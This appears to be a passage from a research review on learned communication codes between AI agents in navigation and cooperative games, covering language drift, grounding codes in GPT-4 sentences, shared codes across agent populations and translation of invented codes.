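Conversation can also make agents perform worse. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) reports that language-model agents working on shared tasks in a simulated environment got in each other's way less when they talked, but completed fewer tasks. The agents mentioned objects that neither had seen and then made plans involving them. They also sent repetitive status messages and ended tasks early because each confirmed what the other had written.

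*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (de Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much performance can suffer when agents exchange messages that carry no new facts. In its rescue game, the agents know the whole building and every victim's needs, so they need to talk only to divide the work. In a test with two agents and two victims, four of the eight open models failed, and the others took 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps as a fixed program that sends no messages. Each setting was run only once, so these figures are tentative.

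### Words, space or the partner

More fluent language doesn't seem to help these agents navigate. Han and colleagues replaced the network that writes the navigator's questions with LLaVA, a general model that takes images and writes text. The fluency of the questions rose from 4.7 to 9.0 on a ten-point scale, but the success rate barely changed (27.0% to 27.3%). When they replaced the network that writes the guide's answers with the language model Llama, fluency rose from 6.8 to 9.0 and success fell to 22.2%. The original networks wrote clumsy sentences, but they had trained on this task and their content was more accurate. The six-word limit in CollabSim didn't hurt GPT-5.5, which supports the same conclusion.

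Weak spatial skill limits agents in realistic surroundings. In *VLN-MME* (2025), GPT-5 navigated alone with step-by-step route instructions and reached the goal only 36% to 38.5% of the time. With a vaguer description of the goal, it succeeded 28.5% to 30% of the time. An agent that often fails with complete directions will also often fail with a perfect guide.

The DialNav follow-up shows this by replacing one agent at a time with a person. In unfamiliar homes, a person guided by the network succeeded 44.0% of the time, while the network guided by a person succeeded 20.0% of the time. The network was apparently worse at walking than at guiding, although a person may also have had trouble locating it on the map from its questions. The percentages are consistent with about 25 games per group, so the gap is only suggestive.

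On simple maps, the difficulty seems to come from working with a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gives two models the same maze but hides a random half of the squares from each, so that the two copies together show everything. The models have to agree on every move. The same models also solve mazes alone, which separates skill with mazes from skill at working together. Hernandez and Wilson summarise the result as showing that models that are capable alone get significantly worse in pairs. GPT-5.5's near-perfect drawings in CollabSim also support this explanation, because the model had the spatial skill and lacked only a view of what its partner had done.

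Chen and colleagues also compared how the two agents described the situation after each action. On the Map Task, the agents agreed most about the state of the task (0.84 on a similarity scale) and less about what the partner was trying to do (0.79). Agreement was lower on the Map Task than on the other three tasks, as one would expect if the agents' understandings diverge without their noticing.

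A follow-up on mazes, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), has each model give the probability that each of the four possible moves is correct. In principle, a pair could then follow whichever agent is more confident. This will work only if the probabilities are accurate, and the confidence scores in CollabSim were inaccurate.

The main cause of failure depends on the setting. In photographed or simulated homes, agents fail largely because they can't see and move well enough. On a drawn map, strong models can handle the spatial reasoning but fail because they don't check where their partner is. Neither problem is specific to English. Agents using an invented code could also lose track of each other's position, but the CoMON agents avoided this because the map-holder always knew where the navigator was.

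### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment seems to test both a learned code and a pair of current language models on the same navigation task. *Robots Ask the Way* comes closest, but its exact data is a code the researchers designed, and only one of the two agents is a trained network.

The gap exists partly because the two kinds of agent come from different research traditions. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods by which language models pass each other internal numbers instead of text. It notes that invented codes usually come from fairly small networks that learn together, whereas these newer methods start from large pretrained models and try to reuse their existing representations.

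Talk the Walk's localization task would be a good place to compare pairs that use invented codes with pairs of language models, because the scores of the invented codes and the upper bound are already known. Both kinds of pair would need the same landmark labels and the same limit on message length, and the researchers would have to count messages as well as successes. They should also let the guide reply, since language models could ask questions and the 2018 agents could not. The maps would have to be new, because a language model may know from its training text where Manhattan's banks and theatres are.

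## Training a code to stay close to human language

Researchers can also combine the two approaches, training agents on task reward while encouraging messages that resemble human language. Some start with a network that already writes English and try to preserve its English during training. Others start with an invented code and try to link its symbols to English sentences.

### How reward wears English away

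The tourist in Talk the Walk ended up writing "bar from bar". This is an example of language drift, in which the language of an agent trained on task reward alone gradually loses its ordinary meaning and grammar.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used a translation game to measure how far a code drifts from human language in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One network translates a French caption into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Training on this reward raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. In one trained pair, the first network used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions, and the second translated it correctly as "Kind".

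Most of the gain in the German score did not require the English to drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the network that writes English and trained only its partner, the score still reached 22.4.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, sentences stop being fluent or grammatical. In semantic drift, words change their meaning. In pragmatic drift, sentences remain fluent and true, but the partner interprets them differently than a person would.

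One example of pragmatic drift comes from a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which one the speaker was describing. The trained listener still chose correctly, because the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence for some other difference between the scenes.

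### Remedies for drift

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward. The first was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the English sentence, which favours fluency. The second measured how well the sentence matched a photograph of the scene, since a fluent sentence can be about the wrong thing. With both terms, the English score recovered to between 23.7 and 26.2, depending on the language model's training text. The German score rose to about 28, higher than with neither term.

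In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied the agent, trained the copy briefly on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's sentences for a limited number of steps. They repeated this until the task score stopped improving. The method needed no photographs or extra human text. Brief imitation seems to pass on regular habits and lose many of the odd ones. In the same translation game, the method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score steady, while unrestrained training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. When the researchers stopped the procedure early and continued with ordinary reward training, the English soon began to drift.

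Lazaridou and colleagues froze a network that writes captions. It proposes 20 captions, and the reward trains only a second network that chooses among them. They also tested each speaker with human listeners, over 400 rounds of the harder version of the game, where guessing is right half the time:

| Speaker | Correct, trained partner | Correct, people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented code | 98% | 50% |
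| Caption writer, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original English | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen caption writer, reward trains the choice | 83% | 86% |

The score with the trained partner didn't reliably predict the score with people. In one test, the two scores moved in opposite directions even though the speaker only chose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When reward also trained the parts of both agents that process images, the partner's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, and people's fell from 92% to 88%.

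### Whether drift is the price of performance

Drift is also a current problem in large language models trained by reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that keeping a model's written reasoning readable may reduce its performance on the hardest tasks.

The proof supports a weaker claim than this because its measure of drift compares a model's reasoning and answers with those people would give. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that almost never does counts as drifting without limit, even if a person could have written every sentence of its reasoning. The translation games also show that limiting drift can raise the task score, at least for small networks that start out weak.

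Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, either by reward or by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer it would lead to. For the two models that had to learn the task nearly from scratch, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. Copies from separate reward runs also followed one another's reasoning less well than copies trained by imitation did. Drifted English therefore seems to have the same problem as an invented code, since it drifts differently in each run.

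### GPT-4's sentences as a target

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, approached the problem from the side of the code. Their method, LangGround, uses two team games:

- In Predator-Prey, three agents on a 5×5 grid must all reach a prey that doesn't move. In one version an agent sees only its own square, and in the other it sees one square further. This is plain movement toward a goal, except that nobody knows at the start where the goal is.
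- In a search-and-rescue game, three agents move between five rooms to find and defuse five bombs, each of which needs wire cutters of certain colours in a certain order. No agent carries every colour. Movement is only part of this task.

Li and colleagues first had three copies of GPT-4 play the games in English through a text interface. They recorded what each copy saw, did and wrote, and turned every sentence into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The trained agents also send 256 numbers. Whenever one of them is in a situation from the recordings and takes the same action, training pulls its message c toward the embedding r of GPT-4's sentence. The loss is

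L = L_task + λ (1 − cos(c, r))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. To translate a message, a program finds the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest.

The agents learned at least as fast as agents using other codes. To test them with an unfamiliar partner, Li and colleagues teamed two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent and translated the messages in both directions. Each team played 24 games, and fewer steps meant a better result. The agents labelled aeComm used an earlier code whose symbols only have to let a decoder rebuild what the sender saw.

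| Team | Prey, sees one square further | Prey, sees own square only | Rooms and bombs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two aeComm agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround beat the code with no link to English in both versions of Predator-Prey and lost to it in the bomb game. Li and colleagues suggest that in harder tasks the reward shapes the messages more than the language does. But the results varied so much from game to game that each of these differences is only about one to one and a half standard errors, so 24 games can't settle which code works better with a stranger. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

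The code also quickly became less like English in situations the recordings didn't cover. On a 10×10 grid, when Li and colleagues supplied GPT-4's sentences for three quarters of the situations, the similarity in the remaining quarter was 0.67. When they supplied sentences for half, the similarity in the other half was 0.30.

### Thirty-two bits instead of 256 numbers

LangGround's messages are long, since 256 numbers take 8,192 binary digits at the usual computer precision. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, kept GPT-4's sentences as the target but replaced the numbers with discrete symbols worth 32 bits. Their method, GLC, trains on four losses at once:

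L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra

L_policy is the ordinary task loss. L_recon comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses what the agent sees into the symbols and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from them. L_align is LangGround's term, 1 − cos(m, r), except that another network turns the symbols into m, a list of 256 numbers, before they are compared with English.

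L_contra is a contrastive loss, which pulls some messages together and pushes others apart. For each message m,

L_contra = −(1/|H|) Σ_h log [ exp(m·h/ρ) / Σ_z exp(m·z/ρ) ]

where H is the set of messages h that teammates sent within five steps of m in the same game, z runs over all the other messages in the batch, including those from other games, and ρ is a small constant, 0.1. The loss is low when m resembles what its teammates were sending at about the same time. This pushes the agents to use one shared vocabulary.

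Too much of this pull should hurt performance, because agents have a reason to communicate only when they know different things. The results fit this prediction. In the version of Predator-Prey where agents see only their own square, raising λ_C from 0.1 to 1 lengthened the average game from 9.6 to 10.1 steps. In the bomb game, a middle value of 0.5 worked best.

### The information-bottleneck argument

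Du and colleagues justify this mixture with the information-bottleneck principle, which treats a good message as a trade-off: it should contain as much as possible about what matters and as little as possible about everything else. In their version, a message C should maximise

I(C; Y, L, C′) − β I(C; H)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. Y is what the task needs, L is the English description, C′ is the teammates' messages, H is what the agent sees, and β sets how heavily extra detail is penalized.

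The four losses match this formula only loosely. Under the principle, the message should reveal less of what the agent sees, but training the autoencoder makes it reveal more, since the decoder has to rebuild the original. The compression comes from the 32-bit limit. The derivation also includes the claim that the information about Y, L and C′ together is at least the sum of the information about each, which is false when they overlap. If all three convey the same single bit, the total is one bit but the sum is three.

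Du and colleagues also raised λ_R gradually during training, which they describe as exploring first and compressing later. This shortened games from 9.6 to 8.7 steps. Every message still had 32 bits, so the total number of bits fell by the same proportion.

### What GLC achieved

These are the average numbers of steps that teams trained together needed:

| Method | Bits per message | Prey, sees one square further | Prey, sees own square only | Rooms and bombs |
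| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| No messages | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

Du and colleagues report success rates only for larger versions of Predator-Prey. With eight agents and three prey on a 15×15 grid, GLC teams succeeded in 79% of games, aeComm teams in 68%, LangGround teams in 58% and silent teams in 28%. With ten agents and four prey on a 20×20 grid, the rates were 72%, 58%, 40% and 15%, in the same order.

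The step counts on the small grid need some caution. If three agents knew from the start where the prey was, the last one would need about 4.6 steps on average to arrive (this calculation is not in the paper). GLC's 4.5 is slightly lower, even though its agents have to find the prey first, and another table in the paper gives 3.6 for the same task. The team probably counted steps differently or used a slightly easier game than the paper describes.

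The pull toward English did not hurt performance here. When Du and colleagues switched it off, games in the own-square version got longer, from 9.1 to 10.9 steps. Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect and suggested that the agents also learn how to act from GPT-4's recordings. With GPT-4 as the unfamiliar partner, GLC teams took 7.9, 14.2 and 18.7 steps, slightly fewer than LangGround teams in each game but more than three GPT-4 agents talking in English.

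Thirty-two bits is also plenty for Predator-Prey. An agent has little to report beyond its own square and the prey's square, if known. Both fit into 10 bits, using a code that a person could write in a few minutes.

### Slow sentences and fast codes for blind users

A sentence takes too long for some users. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired*, give the example of a bicycle coming quickly toward a blind pedestrian, where a spoken description could take several seconds. An invented code could be shorter and might be sent as vibrations, but the user would have to know what the vibrations meant.

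Chen and colleagues tried to make such a code easier to learn by changing what the sender describes, without training the code to match English. A program finds the objects in a picture and links each one to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, and a network learns which objects deserve the most attention. The sender then writes ten symbols, which a listener uses to pick the right scene from several. The graph-based code scored higher than a code learned from plain image features on two measures. Topographic similarity is high when similar scenes get similar messages, and context independence is high when a symbol keeps the same meaning from scene to scene.

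The experiment is far from its intended use. All the pictures show dining tables, computer-generated for training and photographed for testing, so nobody navigates. Both sender and listener are networks, and no blind person took part, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The paper gives no timings for the messages. At a third of a second per vibration, ten symbols would take more than three seconds, while a voice can say "bike, left" in about one.

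### Whether a person could read the messages

Du and colleagues measured interpretability by cosine similarity and BLEU score. The cosine similarity compares a message's 256 numbers with the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation. The BLEU score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, compares GPT-4's sentence with the recorded sentence closest to the message. Each cell lists GLC first and LangGround second. The LangGround scores are the ones Li and colleagues published, because Du and colleagues swapped the two Predator-Prey rows.

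| Task | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prey, sees own square only | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| Prey, sees one square further | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Rooms and bombs | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.51 / 0.42 |

The training optimised this similarity directly, so the scores show that it worked as designed. They are much weaker evidence of readability, because a person would read the recorded sentence that the program looks up, not the 32 bits or 256 numbers. That sentence is always clear English because GPT-4 wrote it, but it is still unclear whether it is true.

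One of LangGround's own examples shows that a message can score high and still be wrong. Li and colleagues left four prey positions out of training and then checked the messages for each. The average similarity was 0.81 for both (1,3) and (1,1). The sample message for (1,3) correctly reads "Converging on prey location at (1,3)", but the one for (1,1) places the prey at (1,0), one square off. Nearly all the sentences in this game are about moving and prey, so they probably resemble one another whatever squares they name. Neither paper reports how similar two randomly chosen GPT-4 sentences are, which is the baseline needed to interpret the 0.87.

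The games with a GPT-4 partner are better evidence, since the partner has to act on the translated messages. But GPT-4, which stands in for a person in both studies, also wrote the sentences that the agents learned from, so it is the partner most likely to understand their messages.

A test with people would have two parts. In the first, a person reads a translated message and marks where the sender and the prey are on the grid. The same person should also read sentences that GPT-4 wrote for that situation, as an upper limit, and randomly chosen recorded sentences, as a lower limit. In the second, the person writes the message, and the researchers check whether the agents go to the right square. Whole games with a human teammate would then show whether any misreadings matter.

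Experiments with picture games have used this design. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) reports 1,000 games in which people listened to agents and 400 in which agents listened to people, with the performance of pairs of people as the upper limit. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several speakers in each session so that listeners couldn't get used to one speaker's habits.

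*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a test for which words are safe to use. Two agents judge the same events, and a term passes only if they rarely disagree about it. Later checks catch terms whose meaning has drifted. Using only approved terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models. The same procedure could work with a person in place of one agent.

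For a vibration code, the test would have to include training, since no user could understand the code at first. Researchers would need to report how many hours people practised and how their response times afterwards compared with those of people who heard a two-word spoken warning.

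## Whether a learned code works with new partners, in new tasks and for people

GPT-4 could work with the LangGround and GLC agents because its own sentences had shaped their messages. When agents invent a code without such a link, a walker does no better than chance with a guide from another training run. Researchers have tried to solve this problem mainly by changing which agents train together.

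### A pair whose members can't understand themselves

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*) trained agents to forage on a 5×5 grid. Two agents must pick up the higher-scoring of two items at the same moment, within ten steps. Each agent sees only the squares next to its own and learns only one item's score, so it depends on its partner for the other score. The agents can't see each other. At each step, each agent sends one of four symbols, which its partner receives a step later.

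Both agents speak and listen here, unlike the guide and tourist networks in Talk the Walk. The team could therefore test each agent with a copy of itself as well as with its usual partners:

| Training | Similarity of the agents' messages | Success with each other | Success with own copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents that also practise with their own copies | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
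| Three agents, paired at random | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Two agents that train only with each other end up with two codes, one for each direction. Each agent has to understand the other's symbols but never hears its own. They are like a French speaker and a German speaker who each understand only the other's language.

A third agent, C, changes this. C has to understand both A and B, which is easiest if they use the same code. Similarly, A's need to understand B and C pushes them towards a shared code, and B's need to understand A and C pushes them towards one. Each agent then speaks roughly the code it already understands.

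Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also prove that agents in a successful group of three or more must have similar codes. The proof assumes that a pair does worse the more the partner's code differs from the one an agent is used to, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof also applies only to agents that trained together.

One experiment tested whether a code spreads beyond direct contact by putting 15 agents in a ring and letting each train only with its two neighbours. When the agents also practised with copies of themselves, the similarity of two agents' messages and their success together declined gradually with distance around the ring, so an agent could still partly understand others it had never trained with. Without that practice, an agent's messages could be more like a non-neighbour's than like its own partner's. This is probably because agents two places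 apart both send messages to the agent between them, while neighbours have no listener in common.

### Success with opposite meanings

The same problem appears in *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), which uses a game without navigation that is small enough to follow completely. The sender sees a red or a green light, and the receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but neither agent knows which. The agents take turns as sender and receiver, and both learn only whether they won.

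Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green calls for closing it. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B correctly opens the switch. When they swap roles, B sends "ba" for green, and A correctly closes it. They win every time, but they use "ba" in opposite ways. If A assumed that B also meant red by "ba", A would conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, they either added a new agent or let agents who had been kept apart play together, then ran another 10,000 rounds. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. "Intent met" is the share of rounds in which the receiver did what the sender would have done if it had received the same signal.

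| Who trained together | Reward | Intent met | Reward after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, then a third joins | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs, then a fourth joins | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of them kept apart, then all pairs | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 |

An average reward of 0.80 means that about nine rounds in ten succeeded, since each loss cancels a win. (This conversion is not in the paper.) Results varied between groups, however. In about 40% of the two-agent runs, the pair had fully shared meanings, and the newcomer joined those groups without trouble. In another 40%, the agents used every signal in opposite ways, and those groups failed to recover full success. A newcomer can't use "ba" for red with B and for green with A unless it knows which one it is talking to.

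Adding agents doesn't by itself prevent this. Four agents split into two groups, each playing only with agents in the other group, also misunderstood each other in about half the runs. Agents in the same group, who had never played together, used more similar signals (0.86 on the alignment measure) than the four did overall (0.64). This effect probably explains the ring. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that at least three agents must all play with one another, and suggest that a pair could train with a third agent and then drop it.

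### Strangers from another group

A code shared within one group doesn't help an agent communicate with a stranger from another. Even within a group, adding more agents may do little to produce a shared code when the agents have fixed roles. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) found that receivers adapt to the particular senders they meet, so the senders are under less pressure to use the same code.

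Kim got separately trained groups to understand each other by replacing symbols with drawings. In this picture game, the sender draws a few straight lines, and the receiver picks a picture of the same kind of thing from ten candidates. Larger groups did better with strangers, and their sketches looked more like the pictures. A drawing's meaning doesn't depend on a group's habits. The closest equivalent in navigation would be an arrow or a sketched route, which none of these studies tested.

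Agents can also agree on conventions in words before they start. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play cooperative games and improve those programs through self-play. The programs achieved the best results on two benchmarks for working with unseen partners, one of them a cooking game. In some games, such as the card game Hanabi, people agree on conventions beforehand, so the researchers also gave the agents shared conventions in ordinary language. They then used the generated programs to guide the choice of conventions during self-play, which led to the highest scores with two kinds of bot trained on records of human games. This isn't a navigation result, and the partners were bots modelled on people rather than real people.

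### What a code must contain to be reusable

Whether a code works in a new task depends on what its messages contain. Suppose a forager sees an item worth 200. It could send the item's location and score, or just "come to mine". Either message lets the pair win the game. If the rules change so that the lower-scoring item is the right one, a partner who knows the location and score can still choose correctly, but "come to mine" now leads both agents to the wrong item.

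Probes could predict the items' positions and scores from the foragers' messages better than chance, but the messages could still have meant only "come to mine", since an agent would mostly send that for high scores. A more informative result is that when both items had high scores, pairs with messages succeeded 85% of the time and silent pairs 40%. A code that could only signal "high" wouldn't tell the agents which item scored higher, so the messages probably carried something closer to the actual score. The team tested the agents on scores they hadn't trained on, but always with the same rule.

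In a second foraging game, the items appear at different times while the agents can't move. The agents then have to pick them up in order of appearance, and can exchange messages only when next to each other. Their messages revealed when and where items had appeared. But these agents trained on this game from the start, so the result doesn't show that a code learned in one game works in the other.

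The two kinds of navigation code should fail in different situations:

| Change in the task | Code for the next move | Code for places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New map, same moves | works if the sender knows the new map | fails for places without a symbol |
| Sender can't follow the receiver's position | fails after one wrong step | works if the receiver knows where it is |
| Receiver moves differently, for example in longer steps | fails | works |
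| Only one message per trip | fails | works |
| Receiver can't plan a route | works | fails |

These predictions are based on what the messages contain, and experiments have tested only parts of them. The BabyAI guides, whose messages nearly determine the next move, could help new learners on other levels. CoMON's code for the goal's direction still worked on longer lists of goals, though less well. Neither experiment changed how the receiver moves or cut off the sender's view of the receiver.

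Some codes that people invent would also carry over to new settings better than others. Kondylidis and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which two people had to coordinate their movements through a map of rooms while communicating only through a modified seismograph. Their signs numbered the rooms, gave coordinates or depicted how a room looked. On a new map, the pair would have to agree on the numbers again. Coordinates would still work on any map with the same layout, and pictures would work in any building with similar rooms.

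### Translating a code by the beliefs it creates

A person who can't learn a code might still use it through a translator. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built one for agents that exchange lists of 64 numbers, a kind of code they called "neuralese". Machine translation usually learns from sentences paired with their translations, but no such pairs exist for an invented code. They therefore treated two messages as equivalent if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

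A listener in situation x_b who receives message z from a speaker in an unknown situation x_a forms the belief

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

which is a probability for each situation the speaker could be in. The translator compares this with the belief that each human phrase z′ would produce, and picks the phrase with the smallest average difference:

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

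D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

In an example with invented numbers, one car sends a message that means it is entering a crossing 90% of the time and leaving 10% of the time. In human games, people who said "going in" were entering 80% of the time, and people who said "ok" were entering half the time. The divergence is 0.04 for "going in" and 0.37 for "ok", so the translator picks "going in". A method that picked the most common phrase might choose "ok", which fits both cases and so doesn't tell the listener whether the car is entering or leaving.

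Andreas and colleagues also prove that if the divergence is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For "going in", the loss is at most 0.27. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, the largest possible loss, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. The proof covers games with one message and one action.

A translation that matches beliefs can lead to the wrong action. In an example from the paper, one language names every shape, and another has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". A listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. To make the listener pull the correct lever for a hexagon, a translator may have to say "few", even though that is inaccurate. The team chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents, but a walker who only needs to arrive might prefer the translation that leads to the right action.

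### The driving game

Andreas and colleagues tested the translator in two naming games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds, and in a navigation game where two cars that can't see each other have to reach their destinations without colliding. The researchers recorded about 400 games between pairs of human players and kept 100 for testing.

A listener received a message and had to pick which of two situations the speaker was in. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Agents were right 85% of the time with other agents' messages, and a simple model of a human listener was right 77% of the time with people's messages. When the messages were translated, accuracy fell to 57% for agents' messages and 61% for people's. The translator preserved little of the meaning in this game, although it worked well for colours and birds.

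In the driving game, agents that shared a code completed 71% of games. An agent driving with a person through the translator completed 67%, compared with 64% when translations were chosen at random. With around 100 test games, that three-point difference could easily be chance. The average reward was 1.93 with a shared code, 1.54 with the translator and 1.35 with random translations, so the translator recovered about a third of the gap between random translations and a shared code.

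The human driver was also a recording of a person's moves and messages from an earlier game, which played back the same way whatever the agent sent. This tests whether an agent can adapt to translated human words, but not whether a person could drive with an agent's translated messages.

### Translating without any shared examples

The 2017 translator needed people and agents to play the same game. The method in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) needed only a set of agents' messages and a separate set of English sentences. In the agents' game, the sender described one photograph using six symbols, each from a set of 64, and the receiver had to find that photograph among ten. The English sentences were captions that people had written for photographs in the same collection.

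The method came from translation between human languages with few paired texts:

1. The researchers trained a language model on a large amount of English.
2. They trained it further on the agents' messages, so that both languages shared one internal representation.
3. The model translated sentences into the other language and back, and learned from the difference between the original and the result. It also practised repairing sentences that the researchers had damaged.

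They varied the difficulty by choosing the wrong photographs in different ways. BLEU here runs from 0 to 100 and compares each translation with the captions for the right photograph:

| Wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the same category, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| From the same broad group, such as cows for a giraffe | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
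| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |

The codes translated best when the wrong photographs were from different categories, which probably rewards naming what is in the picture. Translation quality didn't rise or fall steadily as the games got harder. In the hardest game, the agents used the fewest of the available symbols, and Levy and colleagues suspect that they signalled things like camera angle and background.

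All these scores are low. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, less than on any of the codes, but it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, but they are a poor baseline. Even a real caption for the wrong photograph would share phrases with the right one and probably score higher. A separate measure of how well a sentence fits its picture gave at most 0.19 for the translations, 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions, so the best translations were less than a third of the way from untrained agents to real captions. Some translations also mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, such as a computer mouse. Codes from different training runs differed enough that success on one did not predict success on another.

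### How human-like a code can look

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) looked for training settings that make a code statistically similar to human language. Their agents played a signalling game in which the receiver has to pick out a row of numbers, and the researchers tried 1,171 combinations of settings in four main searches.

Their score comes from *XferBench* (2024), a test they had designed. It trains a small language model on 15 million symbols of the code, then on 2 million symbols of a human language, and measures how well the model predicts further text in that language. The full score is an average over ten human languages, and lower is better. A low score means that training on the code helps the model learn a human language.

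The best codes scored better than all earlier invented codes in the comparison and better than Hindi, but much worse than Mandarin, French and Arabic. Hindi is an outlier because the Hindi text in the test is unusually repetitive. The agents did best with around 10,000 symbols available, of which they used about 1,000. Most earlier experiments allowed fewer than 100 symbols.

The score doesn't measure meaning. The test doesn't transfer the model's word representations from the code to the human language, so only patterns in the order of symbols can help. Swapping a code's "left" and "right" symbols throughout would leave the score unchanged but send a walker the wrong way.

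### What carries over from picture games to navigation

| Work | What the receiver does | Part played by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues | walks on a grid | none |
| Kondylidis and colleagues | opens or closes a switch | none |
| Kim | picks a picture | none |
| Andreas and colleagues | picks a colour or bird, or drives | replayed games and a model of human listeners |
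| Levy and colleagues | picks a photograph | captions |
| Boldt and Mortensen | picks a row of numbers | ordinary text in human languages |

The findings about partners probably carry over, because they depend on who has to understand whom. The foraging agents also showed the same pattern as agents in the switch game while they were moving around and learning to act.

The translation results carry over much less well to navigation. A message about a picture can succeed by naming one obvious thing, but a navigation message depends on where both agents are and what they have already said. People have written captions for hundreds of thousands of pictures, and there is no comparable collection of English for navigation messages. The translator that worked for colours and birds did barely better than guessing about the cars. BLEU would also be a bad test of a translated route, because "turn left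 at the bank" and "turn right at the bank" share most of their words.

The human-likeness score may not suit navigation. In *ELCC* (2024), an earlier collection of invented codes by Boldt and Mortensen, two navigation games produced some of the worst scores, and Unger and Bruni's BabyAI game produced the worst. Codes with little variety score badly on this test, but a guide with only a few moves to name doesn't need much variety. A code can therefore look very unlike human language and still be easy to learn and follow, as Mul and colleagues found when they steered an agent with nine messages.
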